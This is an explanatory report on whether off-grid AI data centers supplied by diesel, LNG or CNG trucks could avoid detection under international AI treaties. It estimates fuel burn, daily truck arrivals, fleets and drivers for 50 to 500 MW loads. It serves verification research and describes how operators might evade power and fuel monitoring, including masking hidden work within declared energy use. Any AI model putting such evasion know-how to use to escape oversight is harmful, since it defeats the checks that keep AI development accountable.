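# Trucking and railing fuel to AI data centers, and whether it could go unnoticed

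## Why fuel deliveries matter for finding hidden AI computing

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The chips work day and night and need a large, steady supply of electricity. Most data centers buy it from the public grid, but a growing number make their own, usually from piped natural gas. A site with neither connection can still run on off-pipeline generation, which means fueling on-site generators with diesel or natural gas delivered by truck or train.

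Fuel deliveries matter to people who design international agreements on AI. Such an agreement might cap the size of training runs or require owners to declare their AI chips. It would depend on inspectors being able to find undeclared compute, which is AI hardware kept outside a monitoring regime that requires its declaration. Researchers have proposed using electricity use to find it. A site running on delivered fuel would be missing from the electricity records, but its fuel would have to arrive by road or rail, where people might see it.

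### Megawatts and chips

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts (kW). A typical American household averages about 1.2 kW (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*), so a 100 MW data center draws about as much as 83,000 homes. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 100 MW load uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour and 2,400 MWh in a day. A site needs enough generators to supply its power, and the amount of fuel they burn depends on how much energy it uses.

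The usual unit for measuring computing hardware is the H100-equivalent, the amount of hardware that matches the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets that performance at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format.

One H100 draws 700 watts, but its server also powers processors, memory and fans. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 130 MW, which is also the figure Scher and Thiergart (2024) give in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 MW for the same number of chips, including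 servers and network switches, with a high-end estimate of 200 MW. Parshall assumes that servers draw 80% of their rated power and adds 60% to that for cooling, which gives about 160 MW.

These estimates fall between 1.3 and 2.0 kW per H100. The upper figure is probably too high for actual H100s, because Teague and colleagues chose 200 MW to allow for denser, newer chips, which also do more computing.

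Newer chips change the conversion substantially. Using the same assumptions about cooling and actual power draw, Parshall estimates that an air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kW at the meter. Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 servers need about 0.66 kW of rated power per H100-equivalent, or about 0.85 kW after the same adjustments.

| Load | Energy per day | H100 chips, at 1.3 to 2.0 kW each | H100-equivalents on B200 servers | H100-equivalents on GB200 servers |
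|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 1,200 MWh | 25,000 to 38,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| 100 MW | 2,400 MWh | 50,000 to 77,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| 500 MW | 12,000 MWh | 250,000 to 385,000 | 500,000 | 590,000 |

The last two columns may be low for a large, purpose-built site. Parshall's cooling allowance suits small clusters in ordinary buildings. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research group Epoch AI puts the total power of an AI data center at about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. At that ratio, the same megawatts would run nearly a quarter more hardware. The figures will also keep rising as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a fixed supply of power, and so of fuel, would support about two and a half times as much computing after two years.

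Even the smallest load in the table is large by the standards of the proposed agreements. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that 25,000 H100s running at peak speed would reach in about 11 hours. Parshall calculates that a run a thousand times larger, spread over two years, would need roughly 20,000 H100s and 32 MW.

### Electricity use as a sign of computing

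Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, included energy monitoring among ten ways to catch violations. An investigator would use grid data or measuring devices to find out how much energy reaches a site, and from that estimate how much computing is done there. As a precedent, they cite economics researchers who compared China's reported growth with its electricity consumption to look for exaggeration. They warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

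The draft treaty relies more on the hardware that carries the power. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which satellites can photograph. An operator could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and also visible to satellites. If investigators found unexplained electricity use, they would send inspectors, who might visit every aluminum smelter in a country to check that none had become a data center.

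Utilities can also look for AI computing in their customers' meter readings, where it shows up as a high load that hardly varies. Engineers measure this steadiness by the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains around the clock comes close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, Parshall found only six with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

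There is good evidence that utilities can find hidden loads far smaller than 50 MW. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose power use averaged more than 3.8 kW. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, an average load of about 97 MW. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were involved at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering its local lines with customers' meter readings, traced the difference, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

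A steady electrical load does not by itself show that a site is running AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar load profiles. Monitoring also requires the utility's cooperation, and a government hiding its own data center could tell the utility not to disclose the load. Foreign investigators would then have to steal the utility's records or look for the transmission lines.

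A meter at a known site can reveal more. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythmic rise and fall in power as a model trains. In simulated data, they detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had not tried to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Measuring how much computing took place is harder. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. He can run the declared work with less energy and use the difference for undeclared work, leaving the total unchanged. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the effect on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's whole declared capacity could go undetected by power readings alone. The figure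 can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. Extra checks, such as re-running the declared work, reduced it to 0.059 at best. Both methods need a trusted meter on the site's supply, so they are of little use until someone has found the site.

### What on-site generation hides

A utility's records cover only the power that passes through its meters. A data center that makes all its own electricity and has no grid connection has no customer account, creates no unexplained gap between the power entering a line and the power customers use, and needs no transmission line. Its generators still give off heat, noise and exhaust, but an investigator has to find these by means other than utility records.

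A private power plant beside a data center is weak evidence of concealment, because on-site generation is becoming common. The research firm BloombergNEF counted about 2,000 MW of on-site gas power operating at data centers worldwide and about 114,000 MW planned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Much of the planned capacity may never be built, but large plants already exist or are close to starting. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that a Vantage data center in Virginia has run entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis say OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 MW each.

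Commercial operators mostly treat running off the grid as temporary. Epoch AI expects almost every site with its own power to join the grid at some point, according to the *Methodology* for its data center survey. Connecting to the grid also avoids some trouble. A campus in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of faults in power and cooling equipment, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). A hidden site would have to do without the grid for as long as it stayed hidden.

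Large on-site power plants normally get their gas from a pipeline. This does little to hide the data center, because the pipeline company meters the gas and would see the same steady demand that the electric utility would have seen. An operator who wants to avoid both companies has few choices. It could use a gas well on the site if the geology allows. Solar panels need no fuel, but supplying 100 MW day and night would take batteries and several square kilometers of panels. A nuclear reactor can run for years without new fuel, but few organizations can obtain one. Almost everyone else would have to bring in fuel by vehicle.

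Three fuels are practical:

- **Diesel** is a liquid oil product that keeps in ordinary tanks and burns in engines or turbines. Data centers already know it well, since most of them have diesel generators for power cuts. Those generators normally run for hours at a time, and supplying a site continuously is a different undertaking.
- **Liquefied natural gas (LNG)** is natural gas chilled to about -162 °C, at which point it becomes a liquid and takes up about one six-hundredth of its former volume. It travels in insulated tanks, and the site must warm it back into gas before burning it.
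- **Compressed natural gas (CNG)** stays a gas. A compressor forces it into high-pressure cylinders on a trailer, and the site lowers the pressure again before use. It needs no deep cooling but takes up more room than LNG for the same energy.

Once LNG or CNG is returned to normal temperature and pressure, it can fuel the same engines and turbines as pipeline gas. A 100 MW load would need at least 24 engines of the Shackelford County type, and a 500 MW load at least 118, not counting spares. Fuel companies use the term "virtual pipeline" for a continuous relay of trucks delivering CNG or LNG to a customer.

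### What verification researchers say about off-grid power

Researchers recognized early that an operator might avoid appearing in the grid's records. Wasil and colleagues wrote that an operator could evade energy monitoring by masking a data center's consumption or by putting the data center inside a power plant. Later researchers have mostly considered off-grid power supply feasible.

Scher and Thiergart write that covert generation of substantial power "may be possible". They cite naval reactors, which produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts on some aircraft carriers. They add that secretly arranging hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over many sites would be difficult for a state but "seems feasible", and they put the power needed at a single site with 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW. The reactor example is weak evidence about diesel or trucked gas, since a reactor's main advantage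 here is that it needs no regular fuel deliveries.

Koopmanschap and Barten call concealment by off-grid generation "relatively straightforward at any scale". They also suggest that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power may make off-grid generation look normal. Their claim about concealment is easy to believe for the smallest sites they consider, with about 100 H100-equivalents and a load of 100 kW, because one modest diesel generator could power each site. A 500 MW site needs 5,000 times as much electricity and, with equally efficient generators, 5,000 times as much fuel, so it is far from obvious that concealment would be straightforward at that scale.

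The draft treaty's discussion of power monitoring centers on transmission lines and does not pursue off-grid supply. Even so, it rates power monitoring only "somewhat useful, but can't be relied on" for authorities searching their own country for clusters of 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Parshall, who makes the most detailed case for searching the grid, leaves off-grid power for future work.

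None of these discussions of off-grid power estimates how much fuel a site would burn, how many vehicles would deliver it, how much the site would have to store, or what the fuel would cost. These estimates matter because fuel may be the hardest part of the scheme to hide. However, a few dozen tankers a day might go unnoticed on a busy industrial road, and the confident judgments may be right.

The first question is whether trucks or trains can deliver enough fuel to keep 50 to 500 MW of computing running for months or years. Oracle has run data centers on trucked gas, but this may not work for the largest loads. The second question is who would notice. Drivers, fuel suppliers, neighbors and satellite analysts might all detect unusual traffic without being able to attribute it, that is, to establish that the fuel serves AI computing and not a mine, a factory or a military base.

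## How much fuel a 50 to 500 megawatt load burns in a day

The amount of fuel a site burns depends on how much electricity it uses, how efficient its generators are and how much energy the fuel contains. For a load that runs around the clock, the formula is:

daily fuel = load in kW × 24 hours × heat rate ÷ energy content of the fuel

The load is the average power the generators supply to the whole site, including cooling. Multiplying the load in kilowatts by 24 hours gives the day's electricity in kilowatt-hours (kWh). The heat rate is the fuel energy a generator needs to produce one kWh, so a more efficient generator has a lower heat rate. American engineers usually state it in British thermal units (Btu) per kWh. One Btu is roughly the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Gas sellers measure in millions of Btu (MMBtu).

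One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so dividing 3,412 by the heat rate gives the generator's efficiency. A generator with a heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kWh turns 34% of the fuel's energy into electricity and loses the rest, mostly as heat.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the usual American reference for the energy content of diesel and natural gas. Its *Units and calculators explained* estimates 137,381 Btu per gallon of diesel and 1,036 Btu per cubic foot of natural gas for 2026. The cubic foot is at ordinary pressure, so the gas figure also applies to CNG once the site has let it expand.

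The energy in a gallon of LNG varies a little with its composition. Blue Roads Solutions, a Texas company that arranges LNG deliveries, uses 82,644 Btu per gallon. Combining the US Department of Energy's figure for a pound of LNG with the density in Elgas' *Liquid Natural Gas* gives about 84,300 Btu, 2% higher. A gallon of LNG holds about 60% as much energy as a gallon of diesel, using the Blue Roads figure.

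### Higher and lower heating value

A fuel's energy content can be measured in two ways, and confusing them is an easy way to get the calculation wrong. Burning diesel or gas produces water vapor, which carries away some of the heat. The higher heating value includes the heat this vapor would release if it condensed, and the lower heating value leaves it out. Engine makers usually quote the lower value because engine exhaust is too hot for the vapor to condense. EIA uses the higher value, which it calls gross heat content.

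The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fuel Properties Comparison* lists diesel's higher heating value as 138,490 Btu per gallon and its lower heating value as 128,488, a difference of about 8%. For natural gas, the difference is 11 to 12%.

Either basis gives the right answer if the heat rate and the energy content both use it. Dividing an engine maker's heat rate for a gas engine by EIA's energy content for gas mixes the two bases and understates the fuel by about 10%. Dividing EIA's heat rate for diesel engines by the lower heating value of diesel also mixes them and overstates the fuel by about 7%, or nearly 13,000 gallons a day at 100 MW.

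Some data sheets use both bases. Bloom Energy's *325 kW Energy Server* (2026) lists the fuel cell's best efficiency as 65% on the lower heating value, but its best heat rate as 5,811 Btu per kWh on the higher heating value. One kWh is 3,412 Btu, so that heat rate is equivalent to an efficiency of 59%.

### Heat rates of engines, turbines and fuel cells

EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* gives capacity-weighted averages of the full-load heat rates that American utilities and independent power producers report for their generators. In 2024, engines burning oil products averaged 10,512 Btu per kWh and gas engines 8,924. Gas engines have improved by about 5% since 2014, while oil-burning engines have not improved. These averages include many old machines, so a new site should burn somewhat less fuel per kWh.

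The manufacturer's data sheet for a new diesel generator gives fuel use in gallons, so no assumption about heating value is needed. Caterpillar's *Cat C175-16 Diesel Generator Sets* lists a generator that burns 174 gallons an hour while supplying 2,500 kW continuously. That is 69.6 gallons per MWh, or about 9,560 Btu per kWh using diesel's higher heating value. Cummins' *Generator Set Data Sheet* (2023) gives almost the same figure for a 3,000 kW set, 70 gallons per MWh, with a tolerance of plus or minus 10%.

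The Cummins rating is for standby use, so it doesn't apply to backup generators that run permanently. Caterpillar rates its own generator at 3,000 kW for standby use, which means about 200 hours in a typical year and 500 at most, but at 2,500 kW for continuous use. A 100 MW load would therefore need 40 of these generators to run continuously, compared with 34 for backup.

The Jenbacher J624 is a useful reference for gas engines. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) identifies it as the engine chosen for the Shackelford County campus. The manufacturer, INNIO (2023), rates the European version at 7,776 kilojoules of fuel per kWh, or 7,370 Btu per kWh on the lower heating value and about 8,200 on the higher.

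A simple-cycle gas turbine, which throws away the heat in its exhaust, burns an average of 10,999 Btu of gas per kWh in the EIA figures, 23% more than a gas engine. The average on oil is 13,083, though it may be skewed by old machines that seldom run. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat to drive a second, steam-powered turbine, and averages only 7,548 on gas, but a large one takes about two years to build and commission, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). Developers in a hurry accept the higher fuel use of simple-cycle turbines because small ones arrive on trucks and can be running within weeks.

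Fuel cells use the least fuel. They turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy's use 5,811 to 7,127 Btu per kWh, so a site running on them would need 20 to 35% less gas than one with average engines. But Pandey and colleagues put their price at $3,000 to $4,000 per kW, about twice that of gas engines. They also run on gas, so an operator limited to diesel cannot use them.

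### Working through 100 MW

A 100 MW load is 100,000 kW. Over 24 hours it uses 2,400,000 kWh.

A constant 100 MW load uses 2,400 MWh a day. Average diesel engines burn 10,512 Btu of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so they would need 25.2 billion Btu a day, or about 184,000 gallons of diesel at 137,381 Btu per gallon. New Caterpillar generator sets at full load would burn 69.6 gallons per MWh, or about 167,000 gallons a day.

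With average gas engines, the day's fuel is 2,400,000 kWh × 8,924 Btu per kWh, or 21.4 billion Btu. At 1,036 Btu per cubic foot, that is 20.7 million cubic feet of gas, and a site running on CNG would need the same amount. At 82,644 Btu per gallon, a site running on LNG would need 259,000 gallons.

The other machines follow from the same steps:

| Generator | Heat rate (Btu/kWh, higher heating value) | Daily fuel for 100 MW |
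|---|---|---|
| Diesel engine, new Caterpillar | 9,560 | 167,000 gallons of diesel |
| Diesel engine, US average | 10,512 | 184,000 gallons of diesel |
| Simple-cycle turbine on oil, US average | 13,083 | 229,000 gallons of diesel |
| Fuel cell, Bloom Energy | 5,811 to 7,127 | 13.5 to 16.5 million cubic feet of gas, or 169,000 to 207,000 gallons of LNG |
| Gas engine, new Jenbacher | 8,200 | 19.0 million cubic feet, or 238,000 gallons of LNG |
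| Gas engine, US average | 8,924 | 20.7 million cubic feet, or 259,000 gallons of LNG |
| Simple-cycle turbine on gas, US average | 10,999 | 25.5 million cubic feet, or 319,000 gallons of LNG |

The choice of generator matters more than any uncertainty about the fuel. A site with simple-cycle turbines needs 50% to 90% more gas than one with fuel cells.

With average engines, a day's LNG for a 100 MW load takes up about 40% more space than a day's diesel but weighs less, at a little over 400 tonnes compared with nearly 600. Both volume and weight limit what a truck can carry, so the number of trips can't be worked out from gallons alone.

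Diesel engines with modern pollution controls also consume diesel exhaust fluid, a solution of urea in water that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. At full load the Caterpillar set uses 13.4 gallons of it an hour, so forty sets would use nearly 13,000 gallons a day. An operator willing to break pollution rules could do without it. Caterpillar also sells an emergency-only version of the engine without this system, and that version burns almost the same amount of diesel, 175 gallons an hour.

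### Part load, spare generators and cooling

The heat rates in the table are for generators at full load. A site without a grid connection rarely runs them that way, because it needs spare capacity in case one fails.

Pandey and colleagues describe how a site using 200 MW might arrange this with 11 MW gas engines. It would install 26, run 23 at about 80% capacity and leave three idle for maintenance or as spares. If one engine stopped, the other 22 would run at slightly higher output. With 30 MW turbines, the site would install nine and run seven at about 95%, because turbines lose more efficiency than engines when they run below capacity.

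Spare generators burn no fuel while idle, but running the others at part load uses more fuel per MWh, by an amount that depends on the engine. The Caterpillar set burns 69.6 gallons per MWh at full load, 75.4 at three-quarters load (8% more) and 86.6 at half load (24% more). The Cummins set burns only 1% and 4% more at those part loads. INNIO Jenbacher (2024) lists efficiencies of 42.6%, 41.4% and 39.0% for one Jenbacher gas engine, apparently at the same three levels, which would mean 3% more fuel at three-quarters load and 9% more at half.

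A 100 MW site running fifty Caterpillar generator sets at 80% load would burn about 177,000 gallons of diesel a day. That is 6% more than forty sets would burn at full load, but less than average US diesel engines would burn to produce the same power.

AI training makes it harder to run generators close to their limit because the load, though steady from hour to hour, can jump within a second. Holbrook and colleagues report swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second at xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. These swings hardly change the day's fuel use, which depends on the average load, but they force the operator to add batteries or keep more generators running. Turbine emissions also rise sharply below about half load, which gives the operator another reason to switch some turbines off and run the rest at higher load.

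If the stated load excludes cooling, cooling can add much more to fuel use than part-load running does. Developers often describe a data center by the power of its computing equipment alone. At Epoch AI's ratio of 1.3, a site with 100 MW of computing equipment draws about 130 MW in total, so it needs 30% more fuel than the table shows. An operator could save some of that extra fuel by using waste heat from the generators to drive the cooling system, which Pandey and colleagues mention as an option for data centers.

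Installed generating capacity is an even less reliable guide to fuel use. The Shackelford County campus will have 2,300 MW of generators for 1,400 MW of computing. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of the difference to cooling and the rest to spare units. To power both computing and cooling, the developer has to install 1.4 to 1.5 times the computing load. That multiple covers peak cooling demand, and average demand is lower. If the whole campus averages 1.3 times its computing load, it will draw about 1,820 MW, and an estimate based on all 2,300 MW would overstate its fuel use by about a quarter.

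A data center also doesn't always run at its full rated power. Servers often draw less than their maximum, and Parshall assumed they draw 80% of it. A 100 MW site that averages 80 MW burns about a fifth less fuel than it would at full power. An investigator estimating computing from fuel deliveries should therefore treat the result as average use, which gives only a rough idea of the number of chips.

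### Daily fuel from 50 to 500 MW

For a given kind of generator, fuel use is proportional to the load. In the table below, the low figure in each range is for new engines at full load and the high figure is for average simple-cycle turbines. Average engines, and new ones at part load, fall between the two. Only fuel cells and combined-cycle plants would need less than the low figure.

| Average load | Diesel (gallons a day) | LNG (gallons a day) | Natural gas, including CNG (million cubic feet a day) |
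|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 84,000 to 114,000 | 119,000 to 160,000 | 9.5 to 12.7 |
| 100 MW | 167,000 to 229,000 | 238,000 to 319,000 | 19.0 to 25.5 |
| 250 MW | 418,000 to 571,000 | 595,000 to 799,000 | 47.5 to 63.7 |
| 500 MW | 835,000 to 1,143,000 | 1,191,000 to 1,597,000 | 95 to 127 |

An operator who planned ahead would aim for the low end of the range to reduce the amount of fuel to be delivered. One who took whatever generators were available might end up near the top. Meta's on-site plant in New Albany, Ohio, which runs on piped gas, combines three models of turbine with a set of gas engines. Pandey and colleagues think its builder prioritized speed over having uniform equipment.

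### Comparison with published figures

Large diesel generators burn about 73 gallons per MWh at full load, according to Kelly's *Refueling Diesel*. He calculates that a 500 MW data center would use 873,600 gallons a day, which is near the low end of the range in the table. Kelly works for Enchanted Rock, which sells gas generators to data centers, and he is arguing that diesel cannot keep a site of that size running through a long power cut, so he has a commercial reason to overstate how much fuel diesel generators use. His figure is still credible, because it is 5% above Caterpillar's full-load consumption and 5% below the EIA average.

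The gas figures also agree with what one developer has ordered. CalEthos (2026) announced that its subsidiary TerraVolt had contracted for 55,000 MMBtu of pipeline gas a day for the first phase of a campus in southeast Idaho, planned at 200 to 240 MW. By the formula, average gas engines would need 42,800 to 51,400 MMBtu a day for that load, and average simple-cycle turbines 52,800 to 63,400. The contracted gas could run about 257 MW of engines or 208 MW of turbines.

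Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the 150 million cubic feet of gas a day contracted for the Nexus Hubbard campus can run about 750 MW of engines. That is about 20 million cubic feet a day per 100 MW, between the figures for new and average gas engines.

Some contracts are for far more gas than the load requires. The pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to supply CloudBurst, a data center developer in Texas, with up to 450,000 MMBtu a day, according to Power Magazine's *Energy Transfer Will Provide Natural Gas to Texas Data Center Project*. The company said this was enough for up to about 1,200 MW. Even simple-cycle turbines would need only about 317,000 MMBtu a day for that load, and average engines about 257,000. The contract sets a maximum, and the customer may have wanted room for peaks or later growth. Using that maximum to estimate the data center's size would give a figure at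 least 40% too high.

These comparisons support the arithmetic, but none is based on metered fuel use at a working data center. Kelly gives a rule of thumb, Holbrook and colleagues convert a contract into megawatts, and the Idaho campus does not exist yet. There is little doubt about the formula, since utilities have tested these kinds of generator for decades, but it is uncertain how a particular site would run them.

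### Fuel for a training run

A training run that draws 100 MW for 100 days uses 240,000 MWh. To generate that much electricity, new diesel engines would burn 16.7 million gallons of fuel and average ones 18.4 million. Gas engines would burn 24 to 26 million gallons of LNG, or 1.9 to 2.1 billion cubic feet of gas. Simple-cycle turbines would burn more, about 23 million gallons of diesel or 32 million gallons of LNG.

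A 100-day training run on 100 MW would perform roughly two hundred times as many operations as the draft treaty on superintelligence would permit. That much power can run 50,000 to 77,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for large-scale training, they would perform about 1.7 to 2.6 × 10^26 operations in that time.

A run that only just reached the treaty's limit would need less diesel than a 100 MW site burns in a day. At 40% of peak speed, it would take about 700,000 H100-hours. At 1.3 to 2.0 kW per chip, that is 900 to 1,400 MWh, or about 64,000 to 107,000 gallons of diesel. The same run on Nvidia's newer GB200 servers would need roughly 40 to 65% as much. Fuel deliveries are therefore a poor way to catch small violations of the treaty, but a better way to catch runs hundreds of times above the limit.

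The operator of a large run can also choose how quickly to burn the fuel. Parshall's example of a two-year run at 32 MW would burn about 39 to 43 million gallons of diesel, more than twice as much as the 100-day run, but only 53,000 to 59,000 gallons a day. A site drawing 100 MW could do the same work in about eight months with similar hardware, at three times the daily rate. Running more slowly reduces the daily traffic and barely changes the total, but the site has to stay hidden for about sixteen months longer.

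## How many trucks or rail cars that fuel needs

The number of daily deliveries a site needs is its daily fuel use divided by the payload of one vehicle, which is the usable fuel that one truck, trailer or rail car delivers. Average engines supplying a 100 MW load burn about 184,000 gallons of diesel, 259,000 gallons of LNG or 20.7 million cubic feet of gas a day. The factor that limits payload is different for each fuel.

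### What one truck carries

A diesel tanker can carry about 8,000 gallons under the American weight limit, which is 80,000 pounds for most trucks on interstate highways, including the vehicle. Diesel weighs about 7.1 pounds a gallon, so 8,000 gallons weigh about 57,000 pounds and leave 23,000 for the tractor and the empty trailer. Kelly also uses 8,000 gallons per tanker. A bigger tank would not help, because the truck would be overweight before the tank was full. Some places set a higher limit, though. Michigan allows trucks of up to 164,000 pounds if they have enough axles, and a government supplying its own hidden site could exempt its own trucks.

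LNG is much lighter, at 3.5 to 3.9 pounds a gallon, so an LNG trailer usually fills up before it reaches the weight limit. Its tank has an inner and an outer vessel with insulation between them, and needs some empty space at the top in case the liquid warms and expands. A typical road trailer carries about 10,000 gallons. LNG also travels in tanks built into shipping container frames, which a crane can move between a truck and a train. Alaska Railroad's *LNG Transport Demonstration* (2016) describes 40-foot containers that each carry up to 7,023 gallons.

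The payload of a CNG trailer depends on the volume of its cylinders and the pressure they can hold, typically about 3,600 pounds per square inch, or about 250 times atmospheric pressure. Steel cylinders that can hold this pressure are very heavy. Hexagon Agility, a large manufacturer of CNG trailers, uses carbon fiber instead. Its TITAN 450 module holds almost half a million cubic feet of gas in a 40-foot frame, according to ESG Review's *Certarus Orders More TITAN Mobile Pipeline Modules From Hexagon Agility*. It holds 25% more gas than the previous model and is 20% lighter. The newer TITAN 510 holds 13% more than the TITAN 450, according to Hexagon Composites' *Hexagon Agility receives significant order from Certarus for Mobile Pipeline modules* (2026).

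The model numbers are probably capacities in thousands of cubic feet, since 510 is 13% more than 450. A full TITAN 450 carries only about 20,000 pounds of gas. Some of that gas can't be used, because it stops flowing once the pressure in the cylinders falls to the pressure in the site's pipes. A site that disconnects trailers at 200 pounds per square inch sends back about 5% of each load.

The next table converts each payload into electricity, using average engines and ignoring the gas left in CNG cylinders.

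| Vehicle | Payload | Fuel energy (MMBtu) | Electricity (MWh) | Time it can run 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel tanker | 8,000 gallons | 1,099 | 105 | 63 minutes |
| LNG trailer | 10,000 gallons | 826 | 93 | 56 minutes |
| LNG container, 40-foot | 7,023 gallons | 580 | 65 | 39 minutes |
| CNG trailer, TITAN 510 | 510,000 cubic feet | 528 | 59 | 36 minutes |
| CNG trailer, TITAN 450 | 450,000 cubic feet | 466 | 52 | 31 minutes |

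A diesel tanker carries enough fuel to generate twice as much electricity as a TITAN 450 load. An LNG tanker comes close to the diesel tanker. Its load holds less energy, but gas engines are more efficient than diesel engines, which partly makes up the difference.

### Trucks per day

The number of arrivals per day is the data center's daily electricity use divided by the electricity one load of fuel can generate. The intervals in this table are for trucks arriving at evenly spaced times, day and night.

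| Average load | Diesel tankers | LNG trailers | CNG, TITAN 510 | CNG, TITAN 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 11 a day, every 125 minutes | 13 a day, every 111 minutes | 20 a day, every 71 minutes | 23 a day, every 63 minutes |
| 100 MW | 23 a day, every 63 minutes | 26 a day, every 56 minutes | 41 a day, every 36 minutes | 46 a day, every 31 minutes |
| 250 MW | 57 a day, every 25 minutes | 65 a day, every 22 minutes | 101 a day, every 14 minutes | 115 a day, every 13 minutes |
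| 500 MW | 115 a day, every 13 minutes | 130 a day, every 11 minutes | 203 a day, every 7 minutes | 230 a day, every 6 minutes |

New engines at full load would need 8 to 9% fewer trucks. Simple-cycle turbines would need nearly a quarter more, or about 143 diesel tankers a day at 500 MW. Fuel cells would need 20 to 35% fewer gas deliveries. Diesel engines with pollution controls also need exhaust fluid, which is heavier than diesel. Delivering it would add about two tankers a day at 100 MW and ten at 500 MW.

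*Oracle moves gas by trucks* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar estimate that SemiAnalysis made for Oracle, in which one large CNG trailer would supply 100 MW for roughly 40 minutes. That means 36 trailers a day, each delivering about 67 MWh, which is somewhat more than the table gives for average engines. The estimate is for Project Jupiter, a campus planned in New mexico that is due to run on Bloom Energy's fuel cells. At the low end of Bloom's efficiency range, a TITAN 450 would last 39 minutes and a TITAN 510 about 44. A TITAN 510 feeding new gas engines would also last 39 minutes. The estimate is therefore sound, although we can't tell from it which trailer or generator SemiAnalysis assumed.

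### The number of vehicles and drivers

Each truck has to load, drive to the site, unload and drive back before it can make another delivery. The number of vehicles a supplier needs is:

vehicles in circulation = arrivals per day × days per round trip

If a fuel terminal is 100 miles from the site, a round trip takes four hours of driving at an average of 50 miles an hour, plus perhaps two hours of loading, unloading and waiting. Each tanker can then make four trips a day, so a 100 MW site with 23 arrivals a day needs about six diesel tankers, and a 500 MW site with 115 arrivals needs 29. If the round trip takes a whole day, the fleets grow to 23 and 115 tankers, but the number of daily arrivals stays the same.

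Fuel for the trucks themselves is a minor constraint. A truck that gets six miles per gallon burns about 33 gallons on a 200-mile round trip, equal to 0.4% of the energy in a load of diesel or 1% of the energy in a TITAN 450 load of CNG. A 1,000-mile round trip would use 5% of the energy in the CNG load.

Drivers are a tighter constraint than tankers. Federal rules let truckers drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, then require 10 hours off. They also cap working time at 70 hours in eight days for companies that operate every day, an average of 8.75 hours a day. Twenty-three six-hour trips a day take 138 hours of work, so the 100 MW site needs at least 16 drivers for its six tankers. The 500 MW site needs about 79, before allowing for holidays, illness and people who leave.

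The 11-hour driving limit also means that the number of trucks needed jumps once a round trip is too long for one shift. At 50 miles an hour, a driver can cover 550 miles in a shift. If the terminal is much more than 275 miles away, the driver has to stop for 10 hours on the way, which lengthens a 13-hour round trip to 23 hours. The supplier then needs nearly twice as many trucks, unless it has a second driver take over. Military drivers might work under looser rules, but they would also have to stop to sleep on long trips.

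CNG needs fewer tractors than trailers, because a driver can leave a full trailer at the site and take an empty one back to the filling station while the generators drain the full one. The filling station has to be on a gas pipeline with enough spare capacity, so a site supplied this way must be within driving distance of one.

### The Certarus contract

A contract announced in April 2026 can be used to check the fleet formula. Certarus, which delivers CNG by road, agreed to supply a large data center with enough gas to generate about 135 MW for two and a half years. It expects to start in mid-2027 and to need about 200 trailers, according to Superior Plus' *Superior Announces Significant Data Center Growth at Certarus*.

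A constant 135 MW load uses 3,240 MWh a day. To produce that, average engines would burn 27.9 million cubic feet of gas, enough to fill 62 TITAN 450 trailers. New engines would burn 25.6 million cubic feet, which would fit into 50 of the larger TITAN 510s. The site would receive 50 to 62 trailers a day, so each trailer in a fleet of 200 would make a delivery every 3.2 to 4 days.

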